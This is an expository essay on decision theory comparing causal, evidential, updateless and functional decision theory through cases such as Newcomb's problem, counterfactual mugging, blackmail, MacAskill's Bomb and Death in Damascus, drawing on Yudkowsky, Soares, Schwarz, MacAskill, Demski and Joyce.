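Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that a self-modifying system that starts with CDT would only partly repair CDT's faults. Their example is a trading program whose original source code a researcher has stolen. The researcher can release a virus that will cost the researcher and the program $150 million each unless the program pays $100 million, but will release it only if confident that the program will pay. The program can rewrite itself after the theft and before the researcher decides.

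A rule of refusing all such demands would protect the program, because the researcher could work out from the stolen code that the program was going to adopt it. But adopting the rule has no causal effect on the stolen copy, so under CDT the program should treat the researcher's prediction as fixed and keep the option of paying, which saves $50 million if the demand comes. It might even spend $49 million to avoid the rewrite. A program that starts with CDT would therefore protect itself only against predictions that its rewrite can still influence, not against those based on an earlier version of itself.

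Joyce seems to accept that CDT's advice can change in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares report that in a private conversation in 2015 he called inconsistency over time rational, a view the philosopher Simon Burgess had already expressed in print. They do not give Joyce's reasons. They cite no published response by him to timeless, updateless or functional decision theory, and neither MacAskill nor Schwarz quotes one in his critique of FDT.

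They answer that "rational" should be reserved for procedures that the best theory of action endorses. In their view, a theory that advises its followers to abandon it as soon as possible deserves credit for exposing its own flaws, but is not a strong candidate for the correct theory of rational choice. This assumes that CDT's advice to abandon it reveals a flaw. Rachel wished for Irene's options without approving of her choice, and an agent who rewrites herself before meeting the predictor does what Rachel would have done if she had known in time.

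Even so, the inconsistency makes some causal theorists uneasy. Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, starts from the intuition that if a plan is rational to choose, it should be rational to carry out. He notes that some forms of CDT violate this for ideal agents whose basic desires are stable and who learn nothing relevant between choices.

### Updateless decision theory

Dai's proposal removes the gap between planning and acting by having the agent judge every act from the planning stage. He set it out in a 2009 blog post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, partly because he saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish timeless decision theory soon. Dai opens by noting that "current decision theories have deficiencies", which show up as paradoxes, but he does not name CDT or Joyce. Newcomb's problem was not his only motivation. His 2012 *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* begins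 with Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about what someone should believe when she cannot tell which of several identical awakenings she is having.

Dai treats the agent as a computer program, S. Its input, X, is a string that encodes all its memories and observations, and its output, Y, is what it does. The world is also a program, or something like one, and it runs S at various points. The agent then decides as follows:

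1. It starts with a list of programs that the world might be, a probability for each, and a utility for each way they might run.
2. When it receives X, it looks for every place in those programs where S runs on X, or where something else depends logically on the result.
3. For each possible output Y, it works out how all the programs would run if S returned Y on X.
4. It adds up the utilities, weighted by the original probabilities, and returns the output with the highest total.

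An ordinary agent would discard the worlds that the input X rules out and raise the probabilities of the rest. Dai's agent leaves all the probabilities unchanged and uses X to identify which output it is choosing.

In most situations this makes no difference. Dai gives the example of an agent that has to predict each draw from an urn of five red balls and five white ones. After one red ball is drawn, the best output is a probability of 4/9 for red, just as if the agent had updated. Worlds in which the first ball was white don't affect that choice. S never receives the input "red" in those worlds, so they add the same amount to the value of every option.

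It does make a difference in a problem called counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives her $10,000, provided it predicts that she would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads. In Dai's version she starts with $100, and if the predictor is perfect, the possible outputs for the input "heads" are worth:

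- Pay: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050
- Refuse: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $100 = $100

Dai's agent pays even though she knows that the coin landed heads and that she will never see the $10,000, because she still gives the tails world its original weight of one half. Paying is the better output even if the predictor is very poor, as long as it makes the reward on tails more than one percentage point likelier. Followers of CDT and EDT refuse, according to the wiki entry, although both would have agreed to the arrangement before the toss.

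Soares and Fallenstein describe this part of the theory as choosing a policy instead of a single act. They argue that an agent loses nothing by choosing policies, since "do whatever updating recommends" is one of the policies she can choose, whereas an agent who updates first cannot always do what the best policy requires. But choosing a policy does not help the trading program if it still judges policies by their causal effects. It would also need to treat the stolen copy's behaviour as depending on its own choice, which Dai's second step provides for.

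### Leaving money in plain view

FDT gives a similar verdict when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000. When she does see both full, CDT and EDT again recommend taking both boxes, while FDT recommends leaving the $1,000.

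A follower of FDT asks instead what her decision function should return when its input is "both boxes are full". Suppose it returns "take one". There is then a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw this and filled the box. There is a 1% chance that it erred and left the box empty, in which case she would see that and take the $1,000. If the function returns "take both", the odds reverse:

- Take one: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
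- Take both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She therefore leaves the $1,000. She can see the million, but when she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines a situation in which the money probably was not there.

Many people find this absurd but think that the hitchhiker should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the two problems have the same structure. In each, someone provides a benefit worth $1,000,000 only if they expect the agent to give up $1,000 after receiving it. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that intuitions differ because of how vivid the money or the desert is, or because the hitchhiker seems to be betraying someone who saved her life. But if paying seems right because of gratitude, the hitchhiker case gives little support to FDT. An agent who cares about keeping her word loses something by walking away from the cash machine without paying, so CDT can also tell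 her to pay.

They also argue that rational agents should never expect new information to make them worse off. A follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold before meeting the transparent boxes, because she one-boxes when she can't see the money and two-boxes when she can. A follower of FDT doesn't need a blindfold, because she one-boxes in either case.

### Blackmail and Bomb

In the cases so far, sticking to the good policy costs the agent $100 or $1,000, but under blackmail it can cost far more. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a blackmailer whose computer program will publish a secret, costing each party $1,000,000, unless the victim sends $1,000 within a day. The blackmailer starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Followers of CDT and EDT pay once they receive the blackmail letter, so they are worth blackmailing. A follower of FDT refuses to pay even after receiving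 it.

She does so only if the blackmailer is accurate enough. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse, the policy of refusing costs her $900 on average, which is less than $1,000. If the error rate is 0.11%, it costs $1,100 and she pays. (The paper prints the second rate as 0.011%, which would make the cost $110.)

In the $1 blackmail case from *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz assumes that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and that the victim knows that nothing similar will happen again, so refusing would not deter anyone. He thinks it would be insane not to pay, even if people who refuse receive very few demands. He writes, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table". He grants that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

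A reader pointed Schwarz to a reply by a LessWrong user called dxu, who argued that the person holding the letter might be only a hypothetical version of the victim, whose choice determines whether the real victim ever gets a letter. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical.

In MacAskill's Bomb case, from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, acting as one would have committed to act kills the agent. She must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, which will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of her and put the bomb in Left only if it expected her to take Right. It gets one case in a trillion trillion wrong. It also left a note saying it had expected her to take Right. She is the last person in the universe, and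 nobody will predict her actions again.

On CDT and EDT she should pay the $100. On FDT she should take Left and burn. Suppose that burning to death is as bad for her as losing a trillion dollars:

| | Value of the policy before the prediction | Value of the act after she reads the note |
|---|---|---|
| Left | −$0.000000000001 | −$1,000,000,000,000 |
| Right | −$100 | −$100 |

Left remains the better policy unless she counts burning as worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. MacAskill thinks the right-hand column is the one that matters. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, on which an agent who is certain of her situation and of what each act would bring her should choose the act with the highest utility. He thinks a similar principle for near-certainty would meet the objection that nobody is ever quite certain.

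Demski replied in the comments that the agent in Bomb is like a gambler who took a bet at a trillion trillion to one, lost, and now complains that the bet was foolish. He thinks a decision problem should include an account of how agents get into it, and that we should judge their choices by the probabilities in that account. Another commenter compared MacAskill's objection to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed. But Bomb is a hard case because the agent can still pay $100 and live, whereas the gambler and the passengers have no choice left once they have been unlucky.

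The commenters' better reply is that paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker also violates Guaranteed Payoffs. The hitchhiker is certain she is safe and that paying will cost her $1,000. Anyone who thinks she should pay for reasons other than gratitude or honesty has already given up the principle and needs another reason to reject Left.

Some defenders questioned the details of the case instead. One asked what the simulated agent saw. If she saw no bomb, then taking Left was obviously right for her, and the real agent can take Right on seeing the bomb without departing from the best policy. If she did see a bomb, then an agent who sees one cannot tell whether she is the simulation. The commenter conceded that someone who cares only about herself would still take Right, and that Dai's theory cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the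 world and not to a particular person's place in them.

Another commenter suspected that the bomb relies on people's poor intuitions about tiny chances of disaster, and suggested replacing it with a $1,000 fine. That lowers the stakes, but the agent would still choose to lose $1,000 when she could lose $100. Posts that link to MacAskill's critique were still appearing in July 2026, including *Pragmatic FDT, and predictors as game theory* and *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*.

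### Good dispositions and irrational acts

MacAskill answers the hitchhiker case without giving up Guaranteed Payoffs. He suggests applying CDT to everything that can be better or worse, including acts, dispositions and kinds of character, and asking what each would cause. Being the sort of person who pays drivers and refuses blackmailers may well be best, since other people can often tell what someone is like and treat her accordingly. He still considers the act of paying irrational, and sees no contradiction in a rational disposition producing an irrational act.

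This explains why people admire the hitchhiker who pays, without making her payment a good choice in itself. Awkwardly, it also implies that a woman who has wisely made herself into someone who pays will then act irrationally because of it, though she would have been foolish to make herself any other way. Demski thinks the levels should agree, so that the best procedure yields the best policy, which in turn yields the best acts. He adds that MacAskill's own method can evaluate an algorithm's output for a given input. If the predictor runs the same algorithm, the best output for the input in Bomb is Left.

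MacAskill's method and FDT would often lead someone to cultivate the same habits, but they differ when the prediction has already been made. MacAskill thinks a disposition is worth having only for what it can still cause, so once the predictor is dead, the agent in Bomb has no reason to become someone who takes Left. A follower of FDT takes Left however long ago the prediction was made, because when she imagines choosing differently, she also imagines the predictor's simulation choosing differently.

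## What should an agent hold fixed when it imagines choosing differently?

To judge an option, an agent imagines a scenario in which she takes it, changing some facts about the world and holding the rest fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares call this scenario a hypothetical, and they trace the whole dispute to how each theory constructs it. Their simplest example has no boxes. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. They know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations, and neither can influence the other. The agent's payoffs are:

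| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The twin prisoner's dilemma has the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the opaque box, and Lewis showed in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. On CDT, the agent holds her twin's act fixed. Defecting then pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does, so she defects, her twin does the same, and each gets $1,000. On FDT, she lets both acts vary together, because her twin's reasoning will reach the same conclusion as hers. Each gets $1,000,000 if they both cooperate and $1,000 if they both defect, so she cooperates.

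On EDT she also cooperates, but because cooperating would be good news about her twin. A case that Yudkowsky and Soares call XOR blackmail shows that this reason is different. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter only if exactly one of these is true: the house is sound and she will pay $1,000 on reading the letter, or the house has termites and she will not pay. On EDT she should pay when the letter arrives, because paying would prove that the house is sound and refusing would prove that it has termites.

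Paying does not get rid of termites. If the chance of termites is p, people who would refuse lose $1,000,000p on average, and people who would pay lose an additional $1,000(1 − p). Under both CDT and FDT, an agent should refuse. When a follower of FDT imagines paying, she imagines the letter arriving in different cases but holds the state of her house fixed.

### Two calculators

FDT therefore needs a kind of dependence that connects the agent to her twin but not to her termites. Yudkowsky and Soares explain it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one can be confident that the other shows it too, although neither affects the other, because both displays "subjunctively depend" on the function they compute. Causal dependence is a special case, so if a scribe copies down what one calculator shows, her note depends on the function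 too. But if both calculators happen to be pink, their colours do not subjunctively depend on each other, because one would still be pink if the other's owner had bought a green model. Similarly, an accurate predictor's forecast subjunctively depends on the agent's decision function, whereas the lesion in the smoking problem is only correlated with her choice.

This idea grew out of Yudkowsky's diagrams for timeless decision theory. In an ordinary causal diagram, arrows run from causes to effects. If someone knows everything that feeds into two separate events, she should learn nothing more about one from seeing how the other turned out. Yudkowsky noticed that this fails for calculations. Suppose she inspects two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, transistor by transistor, and confirms that both are about to multiply 678 by 987. She hasn't worked out the answer, but she knows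 that it is either 669,186 or 669,168, and thinks each equally likely. The ordinary diagram implies a 25% chance that both screens will show 669,186, but she should put it at 50%, because both calculators will give the same answer.

Yudkowsky repaired the causal graph by adding a node for the result of the abstract calculation, with arrows to both screens. He meant this as a way to represent uncertainty, not as a claim that numbers act on physical objects. He then represented an agent's decision in the same way. Suppose a predictor copies Andy, a mind that runs on a computer, at 7 a.m. and runs the copy to see which boxes it takes. The copy's choice and Andy's choice at 8 a.m. both depend on a single node, and Andy should choose as if setting that node. In his 2009 blog post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky had already stated the rule that an agent should choose as though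 she controlled the output of the computation she carries out, everywhere it runs.

Yudkowsky also argues against leaving the node out. A causal theorist who watches a thousand people play Newcomb's game will use their choices to predict what is in the box, but when his own turn comes, he switches to a diagram in which his choice and the box are unrelated. Yudkowsky asks why the theorist thinks he is a special case. The theorist can answer that he was predicting before and is choosing now, and that he cuts the connection to isolate what his act would bring about. That answer is consistent, but it assumes that only an act's effects matter.

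### One formula, two places to intervene

Yudkowsky and Soares state both theories with a tool from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The expression do(X = x) means: set X to x in the diagram, recalculate everything that lies downstream of X, and leave the rest alone. Let V be utility, E its expected value, and x whatever the agent has observed. She should choose the act a with the highest score:

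- CDT: E(V | do(Act = a), Observation = x)
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P stands for the agent's probabilities and G for her diagram, which on FDT includes logical as well as causal connections. FDT(P, G, x) is the output of her decision function given those inputs. On CDT she imagines changing her act, while on FDT she imagines changing the output that produces it. She also rules out, on CDT, every scenario in which she would not have observed x. On FDT, as on Dai's theory, x only tells her which output she is setting.

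In the ordinary Newcomb problem, setting the output to "one box" changes both her act and the prediction, so the opaque box is 99% likely to be full. Setting it to "both boxes" makes a full box only 1% likely. One-boxing therefore has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, the same as under EDT, so she takes one box. But in the smoking lesion problem she smokes, because setting the output doesn't change the probability that she has the lesion.

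Yudkowsky and Soares reject the dominance argument because it changes the act while holding the prediction fixed. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. They conclude that every way of constructing hypotheticals has its own dominance principle, and that none is neutral between theories. If they are right, the dominance principle that favours one-boxing can't be used to refute Joyce either.

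### What FDT takes from Joyce

Yudkowsky and Soares adopt Joyce's theorem, which leaves open the kind of supposition to use, and treat that choice as a "free parameter". They present FDT as closely related to CDT but with a different choice of supposition. Joyce wants hypotheticals to respect causal constraints, and Yudkowsky and Soares want them to respect logical constraints as well.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz doubts that functional decision theory (FDT) can borrow Joyce's theorem so easily. Joyce assumes that an agent's probabilities stay coherent when she supposes something. If her function in fact returns "one box" and she imagines it returning "both", she presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which entails that the function returns "one box". Her probabilities are then incoherent, because she is certain of the arithmetic but denies what follows from it. Schwarz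 points out that blackmail cases conflict with another of the theorem's opening conditions. If the agent supposes that FDT recommends refusing, she should think that she probably never received a demand, in which case she isn't refusing anything.

Demski answers the first problem with logical induction, a method for giving probabilities to mathematical claims without being certain of everything they entail. He concedes that so far it has produced only something closer to evidential reasoning. FDT therefore has the same form as Joyce's theory, but its defenders have not shown that it meets the conditions of his proof.

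In 2009 Yudkowsky complained that CDT receives its whole set of counterfactuals "as mana from heaven", and cited Joyce's book as the example. Joyce's formula does take an agent's causal judgements as an input. But in the same passage Yudkowsky admitted to gaps in his own diagrams, for instance where one computation reasons about another without running it. Eight years later he and Soares still had no method for inferring from observation and experiment which things subjunctively depend on which, and they called this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Causal theorists are better off here, because Pearl has given a detailed account of how to infer causes from such evidence.

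Demski suspects the gap is smaller than it looks. A robot that plays repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself might learn that it controls the simulation more easily than it learns that the two run on separate computers. He also argued that causal theorists face the same problem because physics is mathematics, but he later withdrew this.

### When do two things compute the same function?

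In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that it may be impossible to give an account of when two physical processes compute the same function. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't and omits it whenever ours does. If the sign means the same thing in that country as it does here, the two machines compute different functions. If it means the opposite there, they compute the same function in different notation. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes, and how to interpret them is up to us. Whether an agent and the predictor who simulates her compute the same function would then also be up to us, so FDT would give no definite advice.

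One commenter replied that the two calculators are clearly isomorphic, meaning that each state of one matches a state of the other, and that this is all FDT needs. An agent can treat her "two boxes" and her simulation's "deux boîtes" as the same output. This answers the objection about minus signs, but MacAskill had anticipated a harder version of it. With enough freedom in matching states, very many physical processes count as running very many algorithms. Part of the American economy might match the agent's decision function, and she would then have to imagine it changing along with her choice. Demski agrees that a good account must rule this out, but he thinks we need such an account anyway, because whether an organism is suffering seems to depend on what it computes.

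MacAskill also points out that most predictors don't simulate anybody. One might rely only on the fact that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. Such a predictor runs nothing like the agent's algorithm, so on FDT the agent should apparently take both boxes, although the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. Several commenters saw no problem with this result, since an English person who takes one box doesn't become Scottish. Demski suggested an intermediate answer. If 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children and it shapes how they choose, a Scot who imagines choosing differently should imagine those 10% choosing differently too, which might or might not change the prediction.

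A related objection is that FDT's advice can change abruptly. Suppose that some physical condition makes people one-box and separately causes money to be put in their boxes. This is like the lesion case, so on FDT they should take both boxes. Suppose instead that someone examines the condition, works out what each person will choose and fills the boxes accordingly. The examiner is a predictor, so on FDT people should take only one box. MacAskill imagines a series of cases in between, where the person filling the boxes understands less and less of what they are doing. Somewhere in the series, a tiny change must reverse FDT's advice.

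A commenter called Vaniver answered that decisions often flip abruptly. If one hotel's price gradually rises, a traveller eventually switches to the other, but at that point the two hotels are about equally good. FDT can match this only if subjunctive dependence comes in degrees, as in Demski's fairy-tale example. An agent would then switch to one-boxing once an imagined change in her output makes a full box 0.1 percentage points likelier, the point at which the two options are worth the same. If dependence is all or nothing, a trivial physical difference raises the value of one-boxing by hundreds of thousands of dollars, and MacAskill's objection stands.

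### Imagining the impossible

Even if everyone agreed on which function an agent computes, FDT would require her to imagine it giving an output that it cannot give. Schwarz knows of no good model of how to do this. When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. Schwarz also asks whether an agent who imagines her function returning something different in this problem may hold fixed what it returns in other problems. If she may not, she might choose an act here because of the benefits of a different act in another problem.

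Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the difficulty is technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though it may be necessarily true. An agent only needs to answer questions such as how a particular predictor would have responded if her function had returned something else. People seem to manage this, and it doesn't require a general theory of impossible worlds. The comparison with conjectures works best while she is undecided, because once she knows what her function returns, she also knows that the alternative she is imagining is impossible.

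They also say that causal theorists imagine something impossible by changing the agent's act while holding her decision function fixed. Schwarz denies this. When a causal theorist imagines taking one box, she can imagine her function returning "one box" and the predictor having made a mistake. This is possible because the usual predictor is sometimes wrong. He wonders why followers of FDT don't suppose something equally ordinary, such as "I am the kind of agent who takes one box".

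### Death in Damascus

If the predictor is never wrong, the causal theorist's hypotheticals look stranger. Gibbard and Harper popularized the story of a man who meets Death in Damascus, flees to Aleppo, and finds that Death had an appointment with him there. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death has already written down where he will be tomorrow, based on a perfect prediction of where the agent will be. The agent values survival at $1,000,000, and fleeing costs her $1,000.

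| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

On FDT, she imagines Death's location changing with her choice. Staying is then worth $0 and fleeing −$1,000, so she stays. EDT also recommends staying. On CDT, she holds Death's location fixed, and her preference keeps changing with what she expects to do. If she is 90% confident that she will stay, she is 90% confident that Death will be in Damascus, so staying is worth $100,000 and fleeing $899,000. But once she decides to flee, she expects Death to be in Aleppo and would rather stay.

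Joyce addressed such cases in a 2012 paper, *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory*. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which Soares wrote with the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein, set out his solution. An agent should not act on her first calculation, because its result is free evidence that she has yet to use. If fleeing looks better, she has reason to think that she will flee, and therefore that Death is in Aleppo. She should revise her beliefs and recalculate until the result no longer tells her anything new. If q is her probability of staying, this happens when both options are worth the same:

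$1,000,000(1 − q) = $1,000,000q − $1,000

So q is 50.05%, and each option is worth $499,500. (Yudkowsky and Soares give $500,500, which is correct if she gains $1,000 by staying instead of losing $1,000 by fleeing.) On Joyce's view, she may then either stay or flee.

This stops the endless changes of mind, but she still values each option at nearly half a million dollars while knowing that she will certainly die. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the problem with an example adapted from Ahmed. Someone offers her, for $1, a truly random coin that even Death cannot predict. If she lets it decide where she goes, she has a 50% chance of survival, and her expected payoff is $499,499 after subtracting the price of the coin and allowing for a 50% chance that she pays to flee. Without the coin, she gets nothing at best. Yet she calculates causally that both options are worth $499,500, so she concludes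 that paying for a coin to pick between them wastes a dollar.

A causal theorist can say that the coin makes neither city safer. Wherever Death is, the agent could walk to the other city for free or for $1,000, and the coin can only send her to one of the same two cities. This reply is consistent, but it is harder to accept than two-boxing, because nobody here is rewarding irrationality and the agent knows that she will die if she turns the coin down. Schwarz reports that most causal theorists would not agree that CDT gets Ahmed's case wrong, and Soares and Levinstein allow that some other version of CDT might tell her to buy the coin.

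The Death on Olympus case does not depend on Joyce's procedure. In it, escaping Death is worth $1,000, and travel between the two cities is free. The agent can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus, where anyone who dies gets a conversation with the gods worth $1,501.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
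| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Death will be wherever she goes, so climbing brings her $500 and either city brings her nothing. But both cities dominate Olympus, so on any standard version of CDT she should not climb. The example generalizes the argument, but it is unlikely to persuade a committed two-boxer, because Joyce's reply about Rachel applies here too.

Soares and Levinstein's last case, which they take from Joyce's 2012 paper, is more awkward for FDT. An agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. Hitting him is worth 10, missing him is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. A fifth of the population has a lesion that makes people much more willing to shoot but also makes them miss. An agent who follows Joyce's procedure ends up 25% confident that she has the lesion, so shooting and not shooting both have an expected value of 0. Soares and Levinstein object that if the lesion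 and shooting were almost perfectly correlated, agents who follow this procedure would still sometimes shoot, and would predictably do worse than people who never do.

FDT at first seems to give similar advice, but they argue that the story is incomplete. A lesion can't change what a mathematical function returns, so it must sometimes override the function and control the agent directly. In their completed version, when the function does control her act, her chance of having the lesion is the original 20%. Shooting is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so on FDT she should shoot. They acknowledge that people who shoot may still do worse on average than people who don't, but attribute this to factors outside FDT's control, much as Rachel did with the money that was never in her account.
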